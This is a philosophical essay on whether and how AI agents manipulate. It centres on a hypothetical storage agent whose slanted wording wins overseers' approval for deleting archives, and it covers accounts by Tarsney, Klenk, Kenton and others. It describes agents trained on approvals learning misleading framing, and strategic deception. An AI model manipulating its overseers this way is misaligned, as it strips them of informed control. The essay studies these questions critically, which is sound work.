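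Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it will mislead.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

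Suppose instead that Anna leaves out the same facts only because she does not want to spend the conversation on what she considers a red herring. Breakey thinks it would then be wrong to accuse her of manipulation, because she isn't managing what Bob knows in order to win. Bob could hear the same words in both versions, so the idea that identical messages can differ in whether they manipulate is not specific to AI agents.

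Wording A does not meet Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation. It withholds nothing, and Breakey explicitly excludes emphasis and framing. The example would meet them if the agent knew that the legal department had retrieved two files from this batch last spring, treated this as a coincidence, and omitted it because overseers might become nervous and refuse. Hiding the fact in small print for the same purpose would also be rational manipulation. Omitting it because the prompt has room for only one line would not be, although that excuse becomes less convincing if the agent and the overseer exchange many messages.

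The fifth condition depends on what people expect. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, but overseers are not warned that a maintenance prompt may leave out facts. Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it works only if the other person does not know about it. If an agent added, "I have left out a fact that might make you refuse", it could hardly expect as many approvals.

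Anna is an awkward case for the more demanding intent-based accounts. She wants Bob to reach what she considers the right conclusion for good reasons, so she does not seem to be trying to make him fall short. Noggle's 1996 account would also not count her as manipulative, because she believes she is protecting Bob from an error. Renzo could reply that Bob had reason to weigh the missing facts and that Anna intentionally prevented it. But a simpler way to count her as manipulative is to require only the modest aim she shares with the storage agent, which is to secure a particular answer by controlling what the other person gets to consider.

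### Joan's gifts and manipulative children

Some people seem to manipulate without knowing it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Manne finds it plausible that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to".

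A defender of intent-based accounts can deny that Joan manipulates anyone and say that her relatives' guilt is an unfortunate result of her generosity. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with her giving the largest presents to the people who have neglected her.

The other reply is that Joan has an unconscious aim. This explains the pattern better, and in principle one could check it. If the relatives began to visit every week and the presents shrank, or if presents stopped producing guilt and Joan turned to sighing on the telephone, guilt would seem to be her aim. The reply also fits Manne's further claim, because someone can sincerely intend not to manipulate and have an unconscious aim that conflicts with that intention. But an unconscious aim is easy to attribute whenever an effect happens to suit someone. Without independent evidence of the aim, an intent-based account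 would become an effect-based one.

Young children raise a different problem, because they sometimes act in ways that adults call manipulative but are too young for the complicated intentions that some theories require. Suppose a three-year-old who wants a biscuit cries louder whenever a parent looks round. The child probably has no thoughts about whether the parent is responding properly to reasons, and no plan to conceal anything. Renzo's aim and Whitfield's both seem too sophisticated for this child, but the modest aim fits, provided that the child cries because crying gets biscuits.

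The same question arises for adults who manipulate out of habit. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes manipulation as "an integral part" of how some patients with personality disorders relate to others. Immaturity or illness may reduce how much people are to blame without making their behaviour less manipulative. So even if manipulation requires an aim, finding that aim does not by itself show how much someone is to blame.

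### Two agents that send the same text

An intent-based account implies that wording A in the archive example manipulates overseers only if the agent chose it to get approvals. By that account, the agent that compared the two wordings manipulates overseers and the agent that copied its figure does not, even though both send the same text.

An intent-based account of manipulation can still apply to machines. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* cites the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android called Ava pretends to love a software engineer so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. A real machine with such a plan would clearly count as manipulative on this account.

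It also doesn't make the copied wording acceptable. Graff, in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, observes that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms select what people see online. Graff still considers some of this influence a problem and concludes that it needs a different analysis. The copied wording could be treated the same way, as a defect in the prompt that someone ought to fix.

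Requiring an aim helps assign blame because it distinguishes the two agents. An investigator who finds that the agent tested several wordings and kept the most successful one has learned something about whoever built or trained it to do that. If the agent copied a figure, the investigator should look at the reporting software, which may contain only an honest mistake. Treating both as manipulation would accuse some developers of a scheme they never had.

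If manipulation requires an aim, an overseer will have difficulty identifying it. Renzo points out that Bianca cannot tell from her position whether Al is deceiving her or is sincerely wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents choose their wording to win approval and always send A. The other 90 copy their software, which reports the unneeded share half the time, so 45 of them also send A. Of the 55 agents who send A, only 10, about 18%, are manipulating. An overseer who treated every A as manipulation would usually be wrong, and reading the question more closely would not help.

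Records of how the agent chose its words might help establish its aim, but overseers rarely have these records when they decide. If Whitfield is right that manipulators use methods that let them deny their intentions, the aim will be hardest to establish in the cases that matter most. The overseer's immediate problem is also the same with all 55 agents, because A gets just as many ill-informed approvals whichever kind of agent sends it.

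## The case that effects on the person are enough

On an effect-based account, whether wording A manipulates depends only on the ill-informed approvals it produces. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) gives a detailed account of this kind in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. He proposes it as a stricter standard for AI systems than people apply to each other, and accepts that it will cover behaviour nobody would call manipulative in a human.

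People tolerate a good deal of mild trickery. A car maker may advertise its own safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Buyers have some protection because they have learned to expect this and because sellers are not much cleverer than they are. Tarsney doubts that either protection will hold against AI systems, which can write personal messages to millions of people and may become very persuasive. People may also come to trust these systems too much. Tarsney, for example, follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards.

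### What the definition has to do

Tarsney wants a definition that covers true statements that mislead. A politician can say that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that raises everyone's taxes. A news channel can report one group's crimes endlessly without stating that the group is unusually criminal. Evans and colleagues had proposed a narrower rule, that AI systems should avoid falsehoods they should have recognised as likely false. Users could then catch subtler tricks by asking the system, for example, whether a day of their own research would change their minds. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient, because users may not think to ask, and a capable system could gain enough trust that they don't. Wording A is true, so it would satisfy the narrower rule. An overseer could ask the agent whether another wording would have led to a different answer, but few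 people would ask that about a maintenance prompt.

The definition should also work without any claim about what the AI system believes or intends. Philosophers disagree about whether current systems have beliefs and intentions, and even if they agreed, it would be hard to establish what a particular system intends. The definition can't always rely on the intentions of the people behind a system instead, because a political campaign might use a language model to write individual text messages without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. But Tarsney's main reason is practical. A system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". He allows that an intention could be useful evidence, since a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in more situations than one that doesn't.

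Finally, Tarsney wants to measure influence against what the person would endorse, rather than what is true or good for them. If manipulation meant leading people into choices that harm them, an AI system could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get someone off the sofa, and this would not count as manipulation. Nor would hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Developers or regulators would have to decide which beliefs are justified and which choices are good, and AI systems would end up promoting the values of whoever decided. Tarsney takes no general position on paternalism, but he thinks we should not accept it from AI systems for the foreseeable future.

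He also doesn't require manipulation to be covert, because advertisements, campaign messages and nagging can work on people who know what is happening. Similarly, an overseer who has read about framing effects might recognise wording A as slanted and approve anyway.

### Semi-ideal conditions

To find out what someone would endorse, Tarsney imagines the person in *semi-ideal conditions*. A person is in these conditions with respect to a question or a choice if:

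1. someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to it, and
2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. For the storage agent, the natural equivalent would be everything in the company's records.

Tarsney asks for much less than the perfectly informed and rational person whose wishes philosophers often appeal to. His person has only the available information, which may leave out something important. She has limited time, may reason badly, and may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the records she has seen. Tarsney keeps the conditions this modest so that researchers can put real people in them, or in something close, and see what they choose. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational overseer would do, so anyone using that standard would have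 to guess and could easily substitute their own opinion.

Tarsney defines a statement as *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her actions further from those she would endorse. "Statement" here means any linguistic output of any length, so the definitions apply to an agent's questions as well as its assertions.

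Here, the well-informed person "endorses" what she would recommend for her actual self, who may know much less, rather than what she would do herself. Suppose an overseer has not looked at the log of past file retrievals. A fully briefed version of her would have no reason to open the log, having already read it, but would probably advise the real overseer to look before approving anything.

With beliefs, "further from" can sometimes be calculated. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the legal department will need the archives, and would put it at 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 95%, because it moves her from 30 points too low to 35 points too high. Choices usually have no such scale, so Tarsney relies on how the person would rank her options in semi-ideal conditions. He calls a statement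 manipulative if it tends to make her choose a lower-ranked option than she would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened.

This standard protects the overseer's judgment, which does not always protect the company. An overseer who is leaving next week might read the full briefing and still approve the deletion because someone else will have to deal with the consequences. A question that gets a quick yes from this person has not led them away from a decision they would endorse, even if the company badly needs the files.

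### Counting the archive example

In the archive example, 40 of 100 overseers would endorse the deletion after a full briefing. The table compares this with what happens when the agent says nothing, asks B ("3% of these archives will be needed"), or asks A ("97% of these archives will never be needed").

| Situation | Deletions per 100 overseers | Distance from the 40 endorsed | Of the 60 who would reject deletion, how many approve it |
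|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 40 | None |
| Wording B | 50 | 10 | At least 10 |
| Wording A | 70 | 30 | At least 30 |

Both wordings bring the group closer to what it would endorse than silence does. But wording A leaves the group 30 points away, compared with 10 for wording B. So whether A leads overseers astray depends on what we compare it with.

Tarsney defines manipulation for one addressee at a time, so tallying a group extends his definition. The tally also doesn't show who approved. Under B, the 50 approvals could in principle all come from the 60 overseers who would reject the deletion when briefed, while the 40 who would endorse it all refuse. The approval rate would still be only 10 points from its target, but 90 of the 100 overseers would have given an answer they would not endorse when briefed. A developer who has only approval rates could then mistake B for a fairly good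 question.

### Further away from what?

Tarsney compares what the person chooses with what they would have chosen without the speaker. This works for advertising, because people buy cars whether or not they see a particular advertisement. But an agent's question often creates the choice it affects. If the storage agent never asks, no overseer makes a decision about the archives.

We could treat silence as a choice against the deletion. For simplicity, suppose that all 40 overseers who would endorse the deletion approve it under both wordings, and that everyone who approves under B also approves under A. Silence gives the other 60 what they would want. Wording A gets 30 of them to approve and B gets 10, so by this comparison A manipulates 30 people and B 10, even though both bring the total number of approvals closer to 40 than silence does.

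Switching from B to A changes the answers of only 20 people, all of whom would reject the deletion when briefed. The other 10 who approve against their better judgment would have approved under B too, so choosing A made no difference to them. More data about the overseers could not settle whether A manipulates 30 people or 20.

The result of silence also depends on the agent's design. If the agent deletes any archive that nobody has asked it to keep, silence leads to 100 deletions, 60 more than the overseers would endorse. Compared with that default, A manipulates nobody, because it saves the archives for 30 people who would want them kept and changes nothing for everyone else. A vendor could therefore make a slanted question look helpful by giving the agent a worse default.

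Researchers who define harm mathematically have the same problem. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires any question about harm to specify a default action, and warns that the default need not be "do nothing". When people ask whether a treatment harmed a patient, they usually imagine the patient receiving no treatment or a placebo. By that comparison, the treatment did not harm patients who would have died anyway. The answer could change if the alternative was a drug that would have cured them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also requires whoever uses its definition to supply the default, and finds that the verdict depends heavily on it.

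The best baseline depends on which decision we are judging. If a company wants to know whether its agent should have interrupted anyone, it should compare the question with silence. A complaint about wording A is about how the agent asked, so we should compare A with other questions the agent could have asked. B is one of these, but a question that gave both percentages and listed the departments affected might do better than either. The fact that every question needs some wording doesn't excuse A, because this comparison is between possible wordings.

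### Honest mistakes

If we applied Tarsney's definition to people, Renzo's sincere Al would count as manipulating Bianca with his careful, well-meant warning about the bomb. This seems wrong, which is the most obvious objection to looking only at effects.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by philosophers who want to remove intention from the definition of manipulation, describes a hypothetical Instagram algorithm that an engineer built to suggest interesting videos. After training, the algorithm shows users far-right propaganda and gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and frightened opponents keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this and the algorithm has no intentions, yet it seems natural to say that it manipulates people. The post also takes seriously the objection that an effect alone is not enough. In one example, Daniel, who is three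 months sober, sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like his former partner and drinking companion, and is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but plainly hasn't manipulated him.

The post solves this by requiring more than an effect, though not an aim. The behaviour must exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The algorithm shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching, whereas the stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel. Under this condition, an agent that copies wording A would not be manipulating anyone, unless the software had come to report the larger percentage because that figure gets approvals.

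*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) separates manipulation from error differently. It defines a system's message as manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. The benefit can simply be a higher reward in training. If training rewarded the storage agent for finished clean-ups, approvals benefit it and a copied A could be manipulative, but if its reward was the same whatever overseers said, a copied A is an error. Kenton and colleagues find the distinction useful because developers cannot eliminate every error but can change what benefits the system. Tarsney considers the training objective too narrow a test, but he thinks the alternative, inferring the system's goals from its behaviour, brings back most of the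 difficulties of attributing preferences to it.

Tarsney's own definition contains no such condition, so its defence has to be that "manipulative" means less here than people expect. The definition classifies statements without assigning blame. Tarsney treats whether a system deserves blame as a separate question, and thinks that its mental states might matter there. We can therefore say that a copied A is a manipulative question without accusing the agent or its developers of dishonesty. Many people will hear an accusation anyway. Kenton and colleagues, whose definition is also broad enough to include sad stories and jokes, acknowledge this breadth as a drawback. They accept it from what they call a "safety/security mindset", because they would rather know about each such behaviour, even a beneficial one.

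### Telling deception from error

In the 2026 draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann makes a similar objection to definitions of deception that mention only behaviour. A good definition should meet an *error condition* by not classifying most typical errors as deception. Suppose it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her. If he later accused her of deceiving him, she could answer that she had believed it herself. But her statement moved him away from what he would have believed with all the relevant information, so by Tarsney's test it was deceptive.

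The same thing can happen with a language model. In another of Thormann's cases, a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, though none exists. The model represents this as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the model says yes and links to a forum post. The user is now convinced of something false, even though the model's answer matched everything it had learned.

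Thormann concedes that Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, not deception as something an agent does, but objects that the definition is hard to extend to strategic deception, where a system misleads someone because doing so serves a purpose. Thormann would add internal states that play the roles of belief and desire, including a generalised desire that the other person be misled.

This extra requirement is supposed to help identify dangerous systems as well as define terms. Thormann agrees that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever happens inside it. But a system that tracks what its listener already believes, and adjusts its story accordingly, is more likely to succeed than one that misleads people by reflex. A test for systems that could do this will produce many false alarms if it also flags every hallucination.

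*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the point with a thought experiment about a program that has no beliefs or desires. The program tosses coins to fill in two blanks: "I will/will not trade on insider information. I will/will not admit this to the user." A quarter of the time, the result is "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." This looks like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the program favours the dishonest combination. Biasing the coins towards that combination would make it more common without making the program any more deceitful.

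The storage agent could work like this too. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between A and B each time it needs approval. About 60% of its requests will succeed, halfway between the approval rates for the two wordings. Whenever the coin lands on A, overseers approve deletions they would reject when briefed, just as they would if the agent had chosen A on purpose. But we shouldn't conclude from those requests that the agent is trying to win approvals, or that it would look for another slanted wording if someone banned A.

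Shkolnikov grants that broad behavioural definitions can be useful for classifying risks, but thinks they are too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. The same seems true of Tarsney's definition, which is a good test for a question that an agent is about to send to thousands of people but not for whether to trust the agent. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use separate terms for this reason. They call it "deception" when a model manipulates someone by inducing false beliefs, with no intent required, and "strategic deception" when the tendency to do so responds to rewards or instructions. They admit that their broad term goes beyond ordinary usage, but keep it partly because they are also concerned about "banal" deception such as hallucination.

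### The right answer for bad reasons

The objections so far have been that Tarsney's definition covers too much, but it may also cover too little. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner. If Tonya would endorse staying away, the definition does not count anything Irving says as manipulative, however much guilt or fear he uses. It also does not count the "97%" figure as manipulative when an overseer approves the deletion only because the number sounds reassuring, if the overseer would endorse the deletion when briefed.

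Klenk imagines a version of Othello in which Desdemona really was unfaithful. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. Klenk separates manipulating someone from being manipulated, and argues that people can be manipulated by technology whether or not it has intentions. Othello's complaint would be the same if Iago were an android. This much supports Tarsney, but Klenk's test for being manipulated is whether an injustice explains the person's behaviour. Someone can therefore be manipulated into a true or sensible conclusion, or reach a false one without being manipulated, as Othello would have if his suspicion had come from a bad dream.

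Others who study AI also look at how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that undermines a person's reasoning, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, where the evidence has to hold up when the person examines it. This can still be an effect-based view, since damage to someone's reasoning is an effect on them. People who think effects are enough can therefore differ on which effect matters.

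Tarsney prefers to judge influence by its outcome because a test of the process can count harmless influence as manipulation. People may believe a very trustworthy AI system without deliberating, or a system may use their intuitions to lead them to wise choices. He would ask only whether the people influenced would endorse the result on informed reflection. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent bad approvals. It is less convincing if an overseer's approval is supposed to be an independent check, because a question that gets a yes whatever the facts are removes that check, even when yes is the right answer.

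### What it would cost to measure

Tarsney describes how researchers could test a system directly. Across many people and many kinds of choice, they would record what each person chooses before seeing the system's output, what the person chooses afterwards, and which choice the person endorses in conditions as close to semi-ideal as the researchers can arrange. He calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Testing one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can easily produce new variants that would each need their own test.

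In the archive example, briefing 100 overseers for two hours each takes 200 hours for a single question. At that rate, testing an agent that asks 50 different kinds of question would take 10,000 hours. Measuring what overseers thought about the archives before the agent asked is also awkward, because researchers have to ask them a question of their own, and its wording may influence the answer.

Tarsney's answer is to build *defensive systems*, AI systems trained to spot misleading output and add useful context. Developers could reward such a system when its comments move people towards the conclusions other people reached after long inquiry. Collecting that evidence would be expensive, but developers might need to do it only once for each generation of AI. Whatever the agent's reason for choosing wording A, a defensive system might add below it that 3% of 20,000 archives is 600, and that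 the legal department retrieved two of them last spring.

He thinks defenders have a natural advantage, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. But he notes that a misaligned AI system might need to deceive people only once or twice to gain a decisive advantage. Permanent deletion carries a similar risk on a smaller scale, since one mistaken approval is enough to lose the files. A defensive system's comments are also statements, so they could be manipulative by the same definition. Someone would have to check them against the judgment of people who have had time to think.

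### Briefings have a wording too

Those people will have read a briefing, and its writer had to make the same decisions as the agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a physician who gives both the survival rate and the fatality rate still has to give one first. The choice of which facts to include can also influence people, even when every fact is accurate. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to think about health more than taste. Expertise does not guarantee protection either, as McNeil and colleagues found with physicians.

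Tarsney's conditions do not remove this influence, because he deliberately avoids assuming that people in them reason well. The figure of 40 overseers who would endorse the deletion may therefore depend partly on who wrote the briefing. Suppose 36 endorse it after a briefing that opens with the files the company could lose, and 48 after one that opens with the cost of storage. Wording A, with 70 approvals, is still 22 to 34 above the benchmark, and wording B, with 50, is 2 to 14 above it. The case against A is therefore strong with either briefing, but the case against B is much weaker with the second.

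Researchers can reduce the problem by writing several briefings, varying the order, and giving people more time, then checking whether their answers converge. Clearer figures may also help, as they did in Macchi and Zulato's experiment. If the answers still vary widely with the briefing, the overseers may have no settled view of the deletion that a question could lead them away from.

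## Manipulation as carelessness about reasons

A salesperson who wants a sale usually does not care whether the customer reasons well or badly. Accounts of manipulation that require an aim to mislead leave out this salesperson, while Tarsney's definition includes even people who make careful, honest mistakes. Several philosophers take a middle position, on which a manipulator wants a particular result and cares too little about how they get it.

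### Recklessness about the means

Marcia Baron defended a version of this view in 2014. On her account, a manipulator must aim to get another person to do something but need not aim to deceive or confuse them, because recklessness about the means is enough. According to the Cardiff University post on the Instagram algorithm, most philosophers who work on the topic hold a similar view. They think manipulation requires an intention, conscious or not, to get someone to do something, together with too little concern for them as an agent.

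In criminal law, *recklessness* usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and *negligence* means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Suppose an administrator wants the archives deleted, suspects that wording A ("97% of these archives will never be needed") makes people overlook the other 3%, and sends it anyway. Baron's standard counts this as manipulation, even though the administrator is not trying to make anyone reason badly. If the administrator never suspected that the wording had this effect, the fault is at most negligence.

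This standard is harder to apply to an AI agent. A system can knowingly disregard a risk only if it represents the risk in some way, and it is unclear when a trained model does that.

### Klenk's indifference account

Michael Klenk's account doesn't require awareness of any risk. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they aim for a person to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring this about; and
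2. they disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns the choice of method, and someone can meet it even when good reasons exist. Parents may know that a small child has good reasons to go to bed but choose whichever trick works. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though he suspects it is often permissible.

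Klenk first called the manipulator's fault carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that this word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan in great detail. He now calls the fault *indifference*, because a manipulator can be careful about everything except whether the method reveals reasons.

One of Klenk's examples is a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment. She does not care about it herself, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The voters have reasoned well and reached a sensible conclusion. Klenk still considers this manipulation, because the politician chose her arguments to win votes.

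Unlike the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the account also covers open manipulation. In a case Klenk takes from Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim. Wilson knows what Adams is doing, but he is still using whatever might make her relapse.

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, adopts a narrow reading on which only the influencer's motives matter. He does not count a sincere attempt to reveal reasons as manipulation, even if it leaves everybody confused, but he does count an influence with some other purpose, even if it happens to inform people. Tarsney would judge both cases the other way, because he looks at the effect on people. Klenk defends his reading by comparing manipulation with deception, pointing out that a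 deceiver may accidentally lead someone to the truth.

The relevant motive is the one for choosing a particular way to communicate, which can differ from the motive for communicating at all. Suppose an organisation decides to explain its algorithm to the public because it believes this is right, and must then choose between a text and a video. Choosing video because people learn more from it is not manipulative, but choosing it to win favour is, even if the organisation had a good motive for explaining the algorithm. Similarly, an agent may have an excellent reason to ask for permission and a bad one for how it words the question.

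### From intention to function

Klenk extends the account to machines by replacing the influencer's intention with a *function*, an effect that explains why something is there or works as it does. For example, some websites make it easy to subscribe and very tiring to cancel. The design's function is to keep subscribers, and this explains the design even if nobody now at the company has it in mind.

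Automated A/B testing, in which software tries out versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells most, is closer to how developers train AI systems. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines an owner who only wants an effective page. The winning version may contain a well-known trick, although the owner meant to influence visitors without tricking them. Noggle's definition does not apply, since nobody tried to induce a mistake. On Klenk's account, the owner acts manipulatively by being indifferent to how the page gets its results.

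Both of Klenk's conditions can be restated in terms of function. An influence is non-accidental if its effect on people helps explain why it happens. A non-accidental influence is manipulative if the function of the method is not to reveal reasons. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), also by Klenk, applies the first condition to YouTube's recommender system. Saying that the system "wants" people to stay on the site is an acceptable metaphor because it describes what the system optimises for. The second condition also holds if the system offers whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether a video gives them any reason to watch it.

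The first condition resembles the one the Cardiff University post uses to exclude the stranger who made Daniel want to drink. But the post also requires the influence to bypass people's rational decision-making, and Klenk does not. So the politician with good environmental arguments manipulates voters on Klenk's account but not on the post's.

### An agent trained on approvals

Suppose developers train the storage agent by rewarding approvals. At first it uses A and B ("3% of these archives will be needed") equally often. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies the odds of using A rather than B by the ratio of the approvals they get. If A gets 70 approvals and B gets 50, the ratio is 1.4, so the agent uses A about 84% of the time after five rounds and about 97% after ten.

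A persists because it gets a yes, and by Klenk's functional standard that is enough for manipulation. The agent need not represent an aim, the overseers' likely reaction, or the fact that A plays down the risk.

Klenk suggests a counterfactual test, asking whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen the same push notifications if these had revealed no reasons to be mindful. He writes that "no" indicates manipulation, but this must be a slip, since his definition requires "yes". Designers who only want people to use the app more would send the notifications whether or not they revealed such reasons. Likewise, training on approvals would have kept A even if A had taught overseers nothing.

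Now suppose the developers reward understanding instead. After each decision, they ask the overseer what the company could lose by deleting the archives, and they reward the agent if the overseer can answer. Suppose 50 of 100 overseers can answer after A and 80 after B. The odds of using B now grow by a factor of 1.6 each round, and after ten rounds the agent uses B about 99% of the time. B still gets at least 10 approvals from overseers who would refuse after a full briefing, so Tarsney could object to it. Klenk could not call it manipulative, because the agent keeps using B for helping overseers understand what the company could lose.

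Developers could reward correct answers rather than understanding, training the agent until overseers' answers match those they would give after a briefing. Such an agent might learn to sound alarming when the files matter and soothing when they don't. The overseers would reach decisions they endorse, which meets Tarsney's standard, but they would be responding to the agent's tone, so the agent would still be manipulating them on Klenk's account.

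Another test in Klenk's research agenda compares what a system produces with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. If the two differ, he treats that as a possible sign of indifference. The test works for the two agents above, since one uses A and the other uses B. But it would fail if the overseers were so careful that they approved only well-explained deletions. Training on approvals would then also produce informative questions, so there would be no difference to detect. The agent would be like the politician, giving good reasons only because they work. If the overseers later became tired and less careful, further training on approvals could bring back the slanted wording, while further training on understanding would work against it.

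### What to call it when a machine does this

Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, manipulates in the full sense because she has a plan, but the approval-trained agent may have no plan. One option is to loosen the concept of manipulation so that it no longer requires intention. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson do this in their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*, which the Cardiff University post summarises. They insist that the algorithm itself literally manipulates people, just as a person can.

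Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, starts from Baron's account and considers four views of what technological manipulation might involve. He settles on a hybrid view, on which technologies can relate to people in ways that resemble manipulation. Such a view can take this resemblance seriously without attributing a human manipulator's attitudes to the storage agent.

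Developers would have to change the reward whether the agent's behavior is called manipulation or only manipulation-like. The choice of word matters more for blame. If the behavior is only manipulation-like, any blame has to fall on people, who may not have manipulated anyone either.

This account also risks counting too much as manipulation. Klenk once argued that most AI systems could not grasp causality, let alone what a reason is, and that this was an obstacle to their influencing anyone without manipulation. He later wrote that an account on which all generative AI manipulates would be unhelpful, because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. The move to function offers a way to avoid this result. A road sign does not understand roads, but it stands where it does because it warns drivers of a sharp bend. An agent's question can also have the function of informing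 people, whatever the agent understands.

### Harmless charm

On Klenk's account, a waiter who smiles warmly to get bigger tips seems to manipulate customers, because the smile is not meant to show them a reason to tip more. Klenk accepts that a great many economic exchanges would count as manipulation. He replies that manipulation is not bad by definition, and that whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question.

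This departs from ordinary usage, since people commonly use the word as a moral criticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The reply is also awkward for Klenk, who objects to treating everything between persuasion and coercion as manipulation, partly because this would include dressing up for a job interview, which he agrees does not look manipulative. But an applicant who chooses a suit because suits impress interviewers appears to meet both of his conditions. He could answer that a suit shows that the applicant takes the job seriously, although many people would wear one even if it showed nothing.

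On such a broad account, calling a question manipulative is not by itself an objection to it. Suppose training has taught the agent to begin with "Good morning" because overseers then answer sooner. The greeting has the function of influencing them and reveals no reasons, so it counts as manipulative, as A does. But A produces approvals that people would take back after a briefing, while the greeting only gets the same answer earlier. We therefore have to look at effects to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones, even if they are not part of the definition. Klenk allows for this, since he thinks the consequences for the people influenced can make manipulation worse.

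### Training for approval and understanding

Developers may well want an agent that both informs overseers and gets its work approved. Suppose they give the agent one point for each approval and one for each overseer who can say what the company might lose. With the invented figures above, the totals for 100 overseers are as follows.

| What the developers reward | Points for A | Points for B | Wording that training favours |
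|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 70 | 50 | A |
| Understanding only | 50 | 80 | B |
| Both, one point each | 120 | 130 | B |
| Both, with two points for an approval | 190 | 180 | A |

Klenk tentatively proposes that people with mixed motives can avoid manipulating even if the wish to reveal reasons isn't their main motive. But that wish must help explain their choice of method, and they must be disposed to make the same choice across a range of other circumstances. He wants to capture the idea that manipulators give up on revealing reasons too easily when something else works better.

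When each is worth one point, the reward for understanding does explain the agent's wording, because training would favour A without it. But training switches to A as soon as an approval is worth more than 1.5 points, which could happen if the company ran short of storage and began to value quick deletions. Klenk does not say how wide a range of circumstances the explanation has to hold in, so his proposal does not settle whether this agent manipulates anyone. It may be more useful to treat robustness as a matter of degree. An agent that keeps using B until approvals are worth ten points protects overseers better than one that switches at 1.5, and developers can measure the difference.

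### The model's indifference and the developer's

In *Manipulative Design Through Gamification*, Parmer (2022) describes design as a way to manipulate "at a distance". On this view, a vendor that sells the agent can manipulate the overseers without ever speaking to them. An ordinary manipulator has to watch the victim and adjust, but a designer can rely on people using the product as intended. Even a company too loosely organised to act like a single clever person can therefore manipulate its users. Parmer thinks such design is manipulative when the reasoning it encourages serves the designers' hidden purposes.

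Suppose the vendor advertises how rarely overseers refuse its agent, and knows that slanted wording is the reason. The vendor is then reckless by Baron's standard and has a hidden purpose of the kind Parmer describes. Another vendor might ship the same agent without ever thinking about wording, having rewarded approvals only because they were easy to count. This second vendor is hiding nothing and is not knowingly taking a risk, but Klenk's treatment of A/B testing suggests that it still manipulates people through indifference.

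Negligence seems a better description of what the second vendor did wrong. The Cardiff University post supports this way of assigning responsibility, since it treats the algorithm as the manipulator and says companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing it. A company can fail to do so without manipulating anyone, much as the owner of a dangerous dog can be at fault for a bite.

A vendor can also try to reward understanding and get the training wrong. Suppose a programming error records every approval as a sign that the overseer understood. The developers wanted informed decisions and were not indifferent, so on the narrow reading their attempt is not manipulative. But training has still selected A because it gets approvals, so the agent functions manipulatively.

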